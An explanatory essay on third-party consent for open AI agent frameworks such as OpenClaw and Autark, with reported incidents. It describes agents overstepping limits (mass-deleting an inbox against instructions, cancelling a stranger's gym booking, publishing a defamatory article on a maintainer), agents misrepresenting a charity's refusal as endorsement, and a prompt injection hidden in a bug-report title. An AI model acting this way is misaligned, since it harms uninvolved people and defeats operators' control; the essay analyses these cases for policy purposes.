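# Third-party consent as a threshold for releasing open autonomous agent frameworks

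## What is an open agent framework, and who is affected by one?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, such as Anthropic's Claude or one of OpenAI's GPT models, to carry out a task over many steps. An agent can search the web, open files, write and send an email, read the reply and act on it, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. An agent framework is the software that connects the model to tools, stores its memory and runs it on a schedule. The framework is open if its developer publishes the code under a licence that lets anyone copy, change and run it.

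Open agent frameworks reached a wide audience in early 2026. The software is free, runs on an ordinary laptop, and can be used without applying for access. It also affects people who had no part in the decision to use it. Someone who gets an email from an agent, or finds its code waiting for review in their project, has installed nothing and accepted no terms, and may not know that a program wrote the email or code. The proposed consent rule holds that releasing a framework, or running an agent, is impermissible if doing so exposes such outsiders without their agreement. How much the rule would forbid depends on what agents do unsupervised and how little counts as exposure.

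### The parts of an agent

A language model on its own only takes in and produces text, and it keeps nothing from one session to the next. The framework adds tools and memory. The tools are ordinary code for tasks such as sending email or controlling a browser. When the model's output contains a request for a tool, the framework runs that code and returns the result to the model as text. The memory is a store of notes that the framework makes available to the model in later sessions. Instruction files describe the agent's job, manner and limits. A timer starts the model at intervals, so the agent can act even when nobody has written to it.

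OpenClaw, the best-known open framework, shows how the parts work together. Suppose its operator, the person who installed and started it, sends it a WhatsApp message asking it to find someone nearby who repairs accordions and ask what new bellows would cost. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* describes the first stages. An adapter turns the message into a standard form, with sender, body and attachments. A central program, the Gateway, passes it to the right agent and session, and processes each session's messages one at a time so that two of them can't produce conflicting actions. The framework then assembles the prompt, the text the model will work from, out of a base prompt, a short list of available skills, the instruction files and any settings for that run.

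The model's first output is probably a request for a web search. The framework runs the search and returns the results, the model requests one of the pages, and the framework fetches it. After a few rounds, the model has a name and an address and drafts an email. If the agent follows OpenClaw's default instructions, it shows the draft to the operator and waits. When the operator types "yes", the model requests the email tool, and the framework sends the message to the repairer from the operator's own account. The agent adds a note to the day's memory file. Later, the timer goes off, the agent checks the mail, and the repairer's answer becomes part of a new prompt, which may start another round.

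The repairer is the only person in this example whom nobody asked for consent. That hardly matters here, since a tradesman who publishes an address expects enquiries. But the steps would be the same if the email went to a witness in a court case or to four hundred academics.

### OpenClaw and its instruction files

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Warelay. It later became Clawdbot, then Moltbot after trademark complaints from Anthropic, and finally OpenClaw on 30 January 2026. By early March the project had 247,000 stars (roughly, users' bookmarks) and 47,700 forks (copies people make in order to change the code) on GitHub, a site where programmers publish and share code. In *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, a post on GitHub's own blog, Cochran (2026) called it the fastest-growing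 project in the site's history. Neither stars nor forks measure how many agents are running, so they are a poor guide to how many outsiders OpenClaw has affected.

Version 2.0 followed on 30 August 2026. OpenClaw's announcement credits 933 contributors, 569 of them new, and more than 16,000 pull requests (proposed changes to the code). According to TechSpot, that is about half of all the pull requests the project had ever merged. The work began as an attempt to simplify installation. An easier installer brings in operators who know less about what they are running. In January, one of the project's maintainers had warned that OpenClaw was far too dangerous for anyone who couldn't use a command line.

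The danger comes from what the agent can access. OpenClaw has optional skills for Gmail, calendars and contacts, WhatsApp, text messages, the chat service Discord and home security cameras. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, wrote that the program is most useful when it has complete access to its operator's digital life. A good part of that is other people's messages, photographs and phone numbers.

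A folder of plain text files governs how the agent uses all this. According to OpenClaw's documentation, AGENTS.md holds operating instructions, SOUL.md the agent's persona and boundaries, USER.md a profile of the operator, and MEMORY.md the long-term notes. The framework copies their contents into the prompt at the start of a session. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide from a university research group, stresses that there is little else to it. An operator can change the agent's behaviour by editing a sentence in these files. The agent can edit them too, and its default instructions encourage it to do so when it learns a lesson.

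The distinction that matters most to outsiders is in OpenClaw's default template, *AGENTS.md*, which sorts actions into two groups. It lists reading files, searching the web and checking calendars as "safe to do freely", and puts emails, tweets, public posts and "anything that leaves the machine" under "Ask first". This is a sensible precaution, and an agent that followed it would surprise its operator less often. But the agent asks only the operator. The template doesn't require the recipient's agreement at any stage, so an operator who approves a message to four hundred strangers has fully complied with it.

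The precaution is also weaker than it looks. The same template lets the agent commit and push its own changes without asking. Pushing sends code to another copy of the project, usually on a remote server, which is hard to reconcile with asking before anything leaves the machine. The template also ends with an invitation for operators to add their own rules. For people who want a ready-made list of assistant skills, the documentation offers a substitute, OpenClaw's *Default AGENTS.md*. Installing it overwrites the template and removes the ask-first line, since the substitute's safety defaults cover only secrets, destructive commands and half-finished replies.

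Even where the line is present, it is only text in a prompt, and a model can fail to follow it. Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting. According to Krebs on Security, it began mass-deleting her inbox anyway, and she had to run to the computer because she couldn't stop it from her phone. That failure affected her own inbox, but an agent that similarly fails to follow an instruction to check before sending a message affects the recipient.

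Outsiders do appear elsewhere in OpenClaw's template, mostly as people who might overhear. The agent must not load its long-term memory in group chats, because the operator's private information could leak to strangers. It should also stay out of casual banter and avoid answering the same message three times. In some of these chats the agent receives every message, but the template has no instruction to tell the other members that a program is reading their messages.

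### Autark, a framework without a lock

A 14-year-old Austrian school student released Autark on 9 November 2026, free under an open licence. Antipov (2026), in *Начальник в 14 лет, сотрудники из нейросетей*, a report on the Russian security site SecurityLab, describes a system that works like a small company. The operator sets a task, a manager agent splits it up, and specialist agents do research, write, handle email or program, then report back. The student had found that existing coding agents did single jobs well but left the user to organise the work, which Autark does itself. According to a second report, Antipov (2026), in *14-летний разработчик дал ИИ-агентам полную свободу*, a new task, a timer or an incoming email can start an agent, and the program keeps working after the operator closes its window. This means a stranger can start an agent by emailing its operator.

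Autark's agents act with the rights of the operator's own account on the computer. They can delete files, run commands, install software, send messages and make payments through connected services. They don't run in a sandbox, a sealed-off area where a program can't touch anything else, and no person has to approve risky operations. Autark's documentation states all of this openly. (OpenClaw does have a sandbox, though version 2.0 doesn't switch it on by default.) When the operator first starts Autark, the manager agent asks how much it may do. Antipov sees this as the weak spot in the design, because the model receives the answer as just more text and the agent still has the technical means to do what the operator forbids.

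In the developer's own tests, agents given vague instructions took only minutes to find code repositories, backups, SSH keys (credentials for logging in to other machines) and the settings files where programs often keep passwords. One agent changed the access permissions on a file it had found. The tests took place in a prepared environment, and Antipov knew of no real attack on Autark, which was then two days old. The student doesn't recommend Autark for unsupervised work on sensitive systems and advises people to run it under a separate user account or in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one.

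That is good advice for the operator, but it does much less for anyone else. A virtual machine protects the files outside it, but if the operator connects a mailbox to the agent inside, the agent can still email anyone, and Autark's stop command can't recall sent messages. Most safety advice about agent frameworks is likewise written to protect the operator, who is usually the person at risk from stolen passwords and deleted files.

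### Roles, and two different acts

Five parties influence what an agent does or are affected by it. The developer writes and publishes the framework. Steinberger was the first developer, many contributors followed, and a foundation has looked after the project since he joined OpenAI in February 2026. The operator installs the framework, decides which accounts to connect and starts the agent. The model provider supplies the language model. Everything the agent reads passes through the provider's servers when the model runs there, but when the operator runs a downloaded model at home, the provider sees nothing and cannot intervene. The platform is the service through which the agent acts, such as an email host, a chat app or a booking website.

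A third party is anyone the agent affects who is not its developer, operator or model provider. The term covers the accordion repairer, the other members of a group chat and the operator's colleagues. A platform the agent affects is also a third party, though an unusual one because it has terms of service and can close accounts. One person can hold two roles, as the student behind Autark did by being both developer and operator during the tests. A hobbyist who downloads OpenClaw and changes nothing is only an operator.

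The developer and the operator also do different things, and much of the argument about consent depends on the distinction. The developer releases a framework, which means publishing it so that others can copy, change and run it. The operator deploys a particular agent, which means running it where it can act on the world. Third parties were exposed when someone connected an agent to an inbox, or to a website that other people use, not when Steinberger put the code on GitHub.

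A rule for deployment can therefore depend on the details of each case, such as which accounts the agent has, whom it may write to, and whether a person reads its drafts. The same OpenClaw code running on an isolated machine, with no outside accounts and no outsiders' data, exposes nobody. A rule for release has to be based on what thousands of unknown operators will do with the code, and a developer can hardly seek consent from people whom those operators have yet to choose. Someone could consistently hold operators to a strict standard of consent and still think publication acceptable.

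Developers still influence how agents behave, because they choose the defaults and many operators will never change them. What a careless person's agent does to strangers depends partly on whether the sandbox is on by default and whether the default instructions tell the agent to ask first.

Some cases don't fit this scheme well. The Chinese technology company Tencent has announced services based on OpenClaw, and a firm that adapts a framework and runs it for customers is partly a developer and partly an operator. In another case, the operator was an intruder. In January 2026 an attacker hid an instruction in the title of a bug report to Cline, an AI coding assistant whose makers used an AI model to sort such reports. According to Krebs on Security, the attacker then exploited further flaws to get a malicious package into an official Cline update, which installed OpenClaw, with full access,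 on thousands of machines without their owners' consent. Those owners were third parties to an agent on their own computers, and rules for conscientious operators would not have protected them.

### What counts as exposure

An agent exposes people when it contacts them, studies them, writes about them, puts them at risk, or uses their data or systems. Harm may or may not follow. The kinds differ a good deal in how intrusive they are:

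- Contact is the plainest kind, as when agents in AI Village, a public experiment, sent unrequested email to strangers.
- Study needs no ill will. A researcher who has an agent post in a forum and records how members respond has made research subjects of them, even if every post was friendly.
- An agent can write about someone, as one running on OpenClaw did when it published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had turned down its code.
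- Risk can fall on people who never notice it. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security tester whom Krebs on Security quotes, found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet. An intruder could read months of private messages there and impersonate the operator to friends and colleagues.
- Use of data includes the security cameras. OpenClaw's usage notes recommend keeping the timer on so that the assistant can trigger camera captures, and a camera records whoever comes to the door.
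- Use of systems can cost a person something directly. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, reported in August on an OpenClaw agent that found a flaw in an Australian gym's booking site. It tested the flaw by cancelling the reservation of the person at the top of the waiting list, which moved its operator up a place.

OpenClaw's ask-first line covers sending emails and posting publicly, but not reading, which the template treats as safe. When an agent checks its operator's mail, the words of anyone who has written to the operator may pass through a language model, often on a company's servers, with no outgoing message for the operator to approve. This makes the operator's ordinary correspondents the largest group of third parties for many agents.

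## What have hobbyist and research agents done to people who never agreed?

Most of those correspondents will never find out that a model has read their mail, so few will complain. The incidents that became public in 2025 and 2026 were more noticeable because an agent wrote to strangers, or about one, and someone affected had a blog or a large following. In three cases, the operator or the recipient also published enough of the messages and instructions for outsiders to work out roughly what had happened.

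### AI Village's outreach emails

Sage, a non-profit with loose ties to the effective altruism movement, runs the AI Village experiment, in which agents built on several companies' models pursue open-ended goals together. The experiment began in April 2025, when Sage gave four agents a computer, a group chat and the task of raising as much money for charity as they could (Willison, 2025, *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*). They had raised $1,984 by late September, according to Hawking in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*. Sage has since added models and changed the goal every one to three weeks. It gives each agent a Google Workspace account, which includes an email address, to see how agents cope with real tasks such as running a shop or organising an event.

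In the autumn of 2025, Sage told the agents in its AI Village to reduce global poverty as much as they could. The agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 built a web tool for checking who qualifies for benefits, and the Claude agents began emailing charities to promote it. Agents also emailed games journalists and podcast hosts while pursuing another goal, to create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle. AI Digest, the research initiative that launched the Village, counted more than 120 emails for the puzzle game alone. *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Sage's own account, reports that four Claude models sent about 300 emails in two weeks. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven each, and OpenAI's o3 sent none, so the goal alone was a poor predictor of how many strangers an agent would email.

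Far fewer than three hundred people were affected, because the agents had invented most of the addresses. Sage first wrote that the agents "sent" the emails, and Willison quoted that wording in December of that year. A later version reads "attempted to send" and adds that only a few dozen of the emails reached a person.

Most of the emails also contained errors, and the strangest concerned Heifer International, the only charity that answered. Two agents received separate refusals from different representatives. Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, thinks in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the response was probably automated. One agent reasoned that a refusal showed Heifer had reviewed the tool, and reported this to the others as "social proof". The supposed endorsement was saved to memory as something to include in all future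 outreach. In later emails the agents exaggerated it, claiming that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it around the world, or was using it to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. Sage searched the models' reasoning for a stated intention to deceive and found none.

The agents therefore affected Heifer twice, first by writing to it and then by falsely presenting its refusal as an endorsement.

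### The Christmas thank-you notes

On 22 December 2025 Adam Binksmith, the project's co-creator, gave ten agents the seasonal goal of performing as many random acts of kindness as possible for a variety of people. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. This gave outsiders some say, but only after an agent had contacted them.

The agents mostly confirmed that their emails had gone out by looking for Gmail's "Message sent" notice, then for the email in the Sent folder. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) puts their total at 157 acts by Christmas Day, mostly thank-you emails to developers and educators. A Claude model wrote this log, which comes with a warning about inaccuracies. It mentions one confirmed positive response, from Laurie Blake, who has a chair-caning business in Canada.

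Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language and the UTF-8 text standard, got an email from an AI agent on Christmas Day. Willison used the Village's public transcripts to reconstruct how it was sent. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a GitHub commit (a saved change to code). The resulting page shows the author's email address even if their profile hides it. Over several short sessions, the agent typed in the address, a subject line and six paragraphs of praise, then clicked Send. In the half-hour before, it had written to Anders Hejlsberg, another well-known programmer, and Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python. Its notes listed Linus Torvalds among the next candidates.

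The email included a notice that it came from an AI system and that the project publishes all conversations with that system by default. Even a reply from Pike asking the agent to leave him alone might be published.

He answered on Bluesky instead, obscenely, and wrote that he couldn't remember when he had last been so angry. Much of his anger was at the AI industry's spending and its damage to the environment, so his reaction is a poor measure of what an unwanted email does to most people. Two other complaints were more specific. The developer Dan Abramov told the agents that spamming people wasn't a kindness and asked for confirmation that they had discussed the point. Van Rossum wrote "Stop." (The log puts these complaints at 18:10 on Christmas Day, about eighteen minutes before the agent emailed van Rossum on Willison's timeline. Either another agent had written to him earlier or the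 log has the time wrong.)

Willison objected mainly to the agents taking up the time of outsiders "who had nothing to do with the experiment". He took it for granted that agents make mistakes, and thought Sage had missed the point by dwelling on them. His objection is an early and plain statement of the idea behind the consent rule, since it would apply equally to an accurate and gracious email. His remedy was weaker than the rule, though. He wanted a person to review each message, because he thought a human should decide whether to take up a stranger's time. Binksmith could have met that demand by reading and approving the note to Pike, without Pike ever agreeing to receive it.

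Binksmith replied on Twitter that the agents hadn't emailed many people until recently, so Sage hadn't really grappled with the question. He wrote that Sage had now instructed them not to send unsolicited email, and probably should have done so when they first wrote to organisations during the poverty goal. He thought the emails had wasted very little of anyone's time, but people had reacted worse than Sage expected. He also defended the experiment, saying it is valuable to observe how agents pursue open-ended goals. The agents had switched to preparing contributions to open-source projects, and on the same day, 26 December, Binksmith also ruled out pull requests and comments on GitHub.

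The new rules were only instructions in a prompt. Willison first thought Sage should have disabled the mail accounts, then realised that an agent with a browser could register for free webmail elsewhere. Still, the restriction seems to have had an effect. By the time Kozobarich described the Village in 2026, it had grown to 27 agents running eight hours a day, with rules against unsolicited contact. These rules were one reason the agents struggled to reach donors during a fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders. Sage continued the experiment with some loss of realism.

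### MJ Rathbun and Scott Shambaugh

The best-known case of an agent writing about someone began with a routine refusal. Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month, describes the case in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). In February 2026, an account called MJ Rathbun, which identified itself as an OpenClaw agent, submitted a change meant to make the library faster. Shambaugh closed the request because matplotlib requires a human who understands the code to take responsibility for it.

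Shambaugh's other reason was that he had set the task aside as a "good first issue", an exercise for newcomers, and the teaching would have been wasted on an agent. He explained in a follow-up that describing and benchmarking the task had taken him longer than fixing it would have. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they wouldn't have merged it from anyone.

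On 11 February the agent published *Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story*, an article of about 1,100 words, on its blog. It had searched Shambaugh's past contributions and looked for personal information about him, and it mixed what it found with invented details. The article accused him of prejudice and insecurity and of protecting a "little fiefdom". The agent then linked to the article in the matplotlib discussion and advised readers to judge the code and not the coder, a line Willison quoted. The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected* reports that the agent later posted an apology but kept submitting code to other projects.

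Some readers believed the article. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then published a story about the affair with quotations that Shambaugh had never written. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* gives the reporter's explanation that he was ill and rushing, and had mistaken a ChatGPT paraphrase of Shambaugh's blog for a direct quotation. Ars Technica withdrew the story and apologised.

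Shambaugh became calmer about the damage over time. In his first post, he wrote that the appropriate emotional response was terror. By 9 March, when he spoke to Weiss for *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* (2026), he didn't consider the article libellous and said it hadn't bothered him personally. He worried that some readers would form a wrong opinion of him, and about what someone could do with the same tools on purpose. He also thought he had been lucky, because the agent identified itself as an agent and he had the technical background to understand what he was dealing with.

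The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the article and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. In the account Shambaugh reproduced, the agent ran on a virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data. The operator switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see all of the agent's activity. Its instructions were to find bugs, submit fixes, set its own reminders and blog frequently about its work, so that the operator could read the blog instead of getting messages. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator denied having ordered the attack or read it before publication. After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator replied only that it should act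 more professionally.

The persona file, SOUL.md, was fairly mild. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions, stand its ground when right and champion free speech. What the file labelled its only real rule was, in coarser language, not to be obnoxious or leak private information. Everything else was "fair game". The file didn't tell the agent to attack anyone, and it contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. Theahura, a blogger whom Shambaugh quotes, called it "a very tame configuration". That seems right for the file read line by line, but less obviously right for the whole setup, since the agent had orders to be opinionated, a public blog and an operator who didn't want it to ask first.

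The operator then left the agent running for six more days and never explained why. Shambaugh knew of no further attacks in that time. Surprise might excuse the operator for the article, but it can't excuse leaving the agent running, because by then the operator knew about the article and the reaction to it.

Whether the agent acted alone is still in dispute. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that it wrote and published the article without the operator's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human posed as an AI. His main evidence for autonomy is that the code request, the article and the apology fell within a 59-hour stretch of continuous activity. The agent also researched and wrote its long posts faster than a person could have by hand, and the posts read like a model's prose, whereas the operator's statement is rambling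 and has spelling mistakes.

The 59 hours show that nobody was at the controls the whole time, but they don't rule out human involvement in the article, which took only an hour or two, as Shambaugh himself told Weiss. The operator is anonymous and could have invented both the statement and the SOUL.md file. Outsiders have seen logs only of the GitHub activity. Somebody launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency an hour or two after the story took off, which suggests a possible motive, though Shambaugh thought opportunists were more likely to be responsible. On the possibility that a human was posing as the agent, he cited a Tsinghua University estimate that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents. 404 Media, which reported on the case before the operator came forward, saw no way of knowing whether MJ Rathbun was an autonomous agent. Shambaugh is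 well informed, but his 75% is one person's judgement, and his remaining doubt is reasonable.

Within that 75%, he saw two possible explanations. The operator may have written a combative persona file and then paid too little attention. Or the agent may have made the file more combative by editing it, as OpenClaw's default version invites it to do. The operator couldn't tell him when the lines about standing firm and free speech were added.

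These odds matter more for deciding how much the operator is to blame for the article than for the question of consent. If there was an agent at all, its operator had sent it to projects whose maintainers hadn't asked for it, and Shambaugh was dealing with it before it wrote anything about him.

### An agent with $4.75

In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (September 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier published two emails whose senders said they were autonomous AI agents. According to the first email, the agent's operator had given it a rented server, a limited budget for running the model, a cryptocurrency wallet containing $4.75, and 24 hours to raise the balance to $10. The agent had three rules: it could not use its operator's identity, forge documents or defeat identity checks, or claim to be human if somebody sincerely asked.

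After twenty hours the agent had earned nothing. Most of the obstacles it met were defences against automated sign-ups and spam. Captchas stopped it on four Mastodon servers, GitHub refused connections from its data centre, and a forum deleted its post because the account was less than a week old. But it set up its own mail server, and six of the seven messages it sent were accepted. The email to Schneier asked for nothing and presented these obstacles as a finding that might interest him.

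The other email reported a survey of Lemmy, a network of independently run discussion forums. Its sender had probed 497 of them to read the questions they put to new members. Of the 477 that responded, 257 required a written application, and eight of those had hidden or planted an instruction to catch bots, such as one asking any bot to answer a sum. The sender wrote that it hadn't applied to any of the forums and that it was withholding the name of one because its trap would stop working if people knew about it. The two emails link to different websites and may have come from different agents.

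The agent with the wallet followed its three rules rather scrupulously and announced what it was in its opening line. But none of the rules concerned whether a stranger wanted to hear from it. Forum owners also don't seem to have been asked whether they minded a program reading through their sign-up forms for the Lemmy survey. In the terms used earlier, the emails were contact and the survey was study and use of other people's systems. The harm was close to nil. Schneier called the emails "vaguely coherent" and noted that plenty of humans also write to him about random security problems.

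A reader suspected that a person was behind the emails and asked how autonomous such agents are. Schneier answered "Possibly" and added that both emails read like AI. Their style suggests that a model wrote them, but it doesn't show who decided to send them. Another reader, Clive Robinson, recalled a video in which the mathematician Hannah Fry had an agent sell novelty mugs. By his account, the agent was told it would be terminated if it made no sale, and it emailed about 200 recipients, including a journalist. If he remembered correctly, that makes two agents that wrote to strangers after somebody told them to make money quickly.

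### Intended, foreseeable and unforeseen contact

The operators in these cases differed in how much they could have foreseen. Contact is intended when the operator gives the agent the task of dealing with outsiders. Binksmith's kindness goal is the clearest example, because an agent can't be kind to a variety of people without contacting them. MJ Rathbun's code submissions were also intended contact, since its operator had told it to open pull requests on other people's projects.

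Contact is foreseeable when an agent's goal and tools make it likely, even if the operator doesn't ask for it. An agent that has an email account and must make a game popular will probably write to people who could publicise it, and one that must double its money in a day will probably email people too. Sage's emails about poverty and puzzles were foreseeable in this way. Binksmith admitted that the team hadn't grappled with the issue, which shows how easily an operator can overlook something that seems obvious afterwards.

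Contact is unforeseen when neither the task nor past experience gave the operator good reason to expect it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes tests in July 2026 in which agents acted on real people and organisations, although nobody at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body running the tests, had intended it. The article about Shambaugh is harder to classify. Shambaugh thought the attack was a predictable result of the persona file, if the operator wrote it much as published. A rude public post was surely predictable, but a researched attack on a named person was harder to predict, and Shambaugh knew of no earlier case outside a laboratory. An operator who copied the set-up today would have less of an excuse, because each publicised incident makes similar ones easier to foresee.

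Sage could have offered its acts of kindness to people who signed up for them, and after the complaints its agents started building a website for that purpose. An operator who foresees unwanted contact can also forbid it or withhold the mail account. An operator who doesn't foresee the contact has nobody to ask in advance, so a consent requirement can only apply to the earlier decision to give the agent access to the outside world.

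### How often this happens

Nobody seems to have counted these incidents. In November 2026, nine months after the article about Shambaugh, the researcher J. Nathan Matias asked on Mastodon whether anyone was collecting examples of harassment by AI agents. Matias (2026) predicted that both deliberate and accidental harassment would become more common.

The known cases are a skewed sample. Pike, van Rossum and Schneier are famous in their field, so an angry post by one of them becomes news, while a charity worker who deletes an odd email leaves no public record. The agents in all three cases also identified themselves as AI, and an agent that passes for a person may never be reported. Other distortions make the problem look bigger, since strange stories spread further than dull ones and some supposed agents may be people. Shambaugh told Weiss that most of the poor AI-made contributions to his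 project still came from people using chatbots or agents, not from agents acting by themselves.

The available counts cover only part of what agents have done to people who never agreed. The kindness campaign's 157 acts drew one confirmed warm reply and objections from three well-known people. The other recipients' silence could mean that they were indifferent or annoyed, or that a spam filter caught the message. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 test runs and no resulting harm, but the conditions were unlike ordinary use and it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, but a scan for hacking wouldn't detect lesser intrusions such as unwanted thank-you notes. Both organisations were checking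 their own records. When an agent runs on a hobbyist's laptop, the logs stay with the operator, who may have set up the agent to avoid having to read them.

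## What would a consent rule require?

Willison complained that the AI Village emails took up the time of people outside the experiment. At least three different rules would answer that complaint, and they forbid very different amounts:

- The contact rule: no agent may contact or act on a person who has not agreed.
- The experiment rule: nobody may run an experiment that foreseeably exposes people who have not agreed.
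- The release rule: nobody may release a framework whose ordinary use exposes people who have not agreed.

The contact rule applies to single acts, so an operator can comply with it and keep the agent running by limiting it to people who have said yes. The operator's intentions don't matter, so the AISI tests would have broken the rule when agents acted on outsiders, even though nobody had meant them to. But the rule doesn't cover an agent that silently reads its operator's inbox, because that agent contacts nobody. Broadening "act on" to include reading would cover this case, but it would also ban most email assistants.

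The experiment rule applies to the decision to start. Binksmith would have broken it by setting the kindness goal, even if the mail server had failed and no message had gone out. The rule covers every kind of exposure the operator could have foreseen, including study and the use of data. "Experiment" has to mean any deployment, since otherwise a hobbyist could escape the rule by calling the project something else.

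The release rule is far stricter than the contact rule because it keeps the framework from everyone, including people who would have exposed no one. The contact rule would let a student run OpenClaw on an isolated machine with invented data, but under the release rule the student would have no OpenClaw to run. One of the framework's purposes is to handle its operator's mail, which exposes everyone who writes to the operator, and the developer could not have asked any of them for consent.

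Without the words "ordinary use", the release rule would forbid almost every popular framework, because somebody would use each one to expose a stranger. Suppose 10,000 people install a program that can reach the internet, and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing a stranger with it. The chance that none of them does so is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about one in 22,000. "Ordinary use" could mean what the documentation recommends, what the default settings do or what most operators do, and these can differ. OpenClaw's default instructions put sending email under "Ask first", while its usage notes encourage operators to let a timer trigger camera captures. It is also hard to find out what most operators do.

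### What makes an agreement valid

All three rules depend on what counts as consent. Medicine has the most developed account, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* sets out its parts. A person consents to someone doing a particular thing, under a particular description. A man who lets a doctor touch him as part of a cancer examination has not agreed to the same touch for another purpose. Likewise, a maintainer who agrees to receive a bug fix from an agent has not agreed to anything else the agent might do. If Shambaugh had welcomed MJ Rathbun's code, he would not have been consenting to the article about him.

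Consent is valid if the person is capable of deciding, has the relevant information, understands it and chooses voluntarily. Usually the person must also be able to withdraw it. In medicine, these demanding standards apply to substantial interventions, and a doctor who looks at a mole on a patient's cheek from across the desk may not need consent at all. The contact rule has no exemption for minor contact, so applying the same standards unchanged would make it stricter than medicine. Even someone sending a thank-you note would need the recipient's consent to meet all of them.

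An operator could meet the information condition for consent without being able to predict what an agent will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that ethicists accept that people can give informed consent to a treatment whose side effects science has not yet discovered. A person could likewise agree to deal with an unpredictable program, provided the operator admitted that it was unpredictable. The difficulty is the range of things that might happen. Someone who agrees to deal with an agent that has a browser, a mailbox and a blog has agreed to almost anything, and bioethicists usually oppose letting patients give such open-ended consent. An operator can narrow the range by removing tools. If an agent can only submit code to one project, the maintainers know what they are agreeing to even though nobody can predict the code. The software has to enforce this limit, because an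 instruction in the prompt is not enough.

Informing people is easier than making sure they understand. Many participants in medical trials misjudge the risks or don't realize they may get a placebo, even after a plain explanation. Some philosophers think valid consent requires only a fair chance to understand, while others think it requires actual understanding. With agents, people often don't get even a fair chance. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026), a study of an agent called Liv in private group chats, describes a mother who agreed to Liv's presence when the study's first author asked. Nobody explained to the group that Liv would process every message and image, and could store them in files that one member owned. The study describes this gap as "consent to presence is not consent to ingestion". The members also couldn't tell whether Liv was replying on its operator's orders, under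 a standing instruction or unprompted, so they didn't know whom they were dealing with.

Consent given under threat is not voluntary. Few operators threaten anybody, but fear can invalidate consent too. In medicine, a patient's consent can be invalid if they have good reason to fear worse care for refusing, even without any threat from the doctor. Maintainers who have read about Shambaugh might accept an agent's code to avoid an article about themselves. One known case is weak evidence for such a fear, but an operator who can't predict what the agent will do can't honestly promise that a refusal will have no consequences. Pressure from colleagues is more common. If a team puts an agent in its chat channel, an employee can refuse only by leaving the channel, and with it much of the team's work.

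Withdrawal fails for a more mechanical reason. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of thirty experts who met in Valencia in March 2026 to discuss the security and privacy of agents. Existing systems treat consent as a single event, but an agent's task may involve many steps and several services. An agent booking a table may give the user's address to one restaurant, fail to get a booking and move on to another, and the first restaurant still has the address. If the user then withdraws consent, the withdrawal may never reach a second agent working on the task. Asking before each step would not solve the problem, because people click through repeated requests as they do with cookie banners. The paper suggests asking only when an agent departs from its expected path, but leaves open how large a departure should trigger the question.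 All of this concerns users, who can at least switch the program off, whereas a stranger who has received an email from an agent can only reply.

An agent that writes to ask for permission has already contacted the person, so the contact rule must either exempt a first request or require a human to make it. If first requests are exempt, a thousand agents may each send one. Requiring a human protects strangers better because it takes operators more time.

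### Substitutes for asking

Operators rarely ask third parties for consent, and those who defend their agents tend to point to some sign that the person wouldn't mind. The oldest such sign is tacit consent, which a person gives through conduct or silence. A patient who watches a nurse approach with a syringe and says nothing has consented, because both know what silence means in that setting. NATO similarly adopts some decisions by circulating a text and treating silence at the deadline as assent. Critics quoted in work on medical ethics insist that without such a convention, silence can't be read as agreement.

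An accordion repairer who advertises an email address has tacitly agreed to receive enquiries about accordions. But the agent extracted Pike's address from the technical record of a code change, which no convention treats as an invitation to write. Even people who advertise an address expect each correspondent to spend a few minutes writing, which limits how many messages they receive. An agent removes that effort, so the existing convention may not cover messages sent by agents.

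Defenders sometimes appeal to presumed consent, the claim that most people would have agreed if someone had asked. Some countries use this claim to justify taking organs from dead people who had not objected. There the argument rests largely on the size of the benefit to the recipient and the ease of opting out. An unrequested email offers little benefit, and Pike had no opt-out list to join.

Website owners have such a list in robots.txt, a file that names the pages automated visitors should leave alone, though compliance is voluntary. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* gives figures from the firm TollBit for the first half of 2026. About 15% of the AI page-fetchers that TollBit could identify on the European sites it covered reached pages the owners had ruled out. OpenAI argues that the file may not apply to its fetcher because a person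 asked for the page. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that Google takes a similar view of fetchers its users trigger, while Anthropic states that all three of its bots respect the file.

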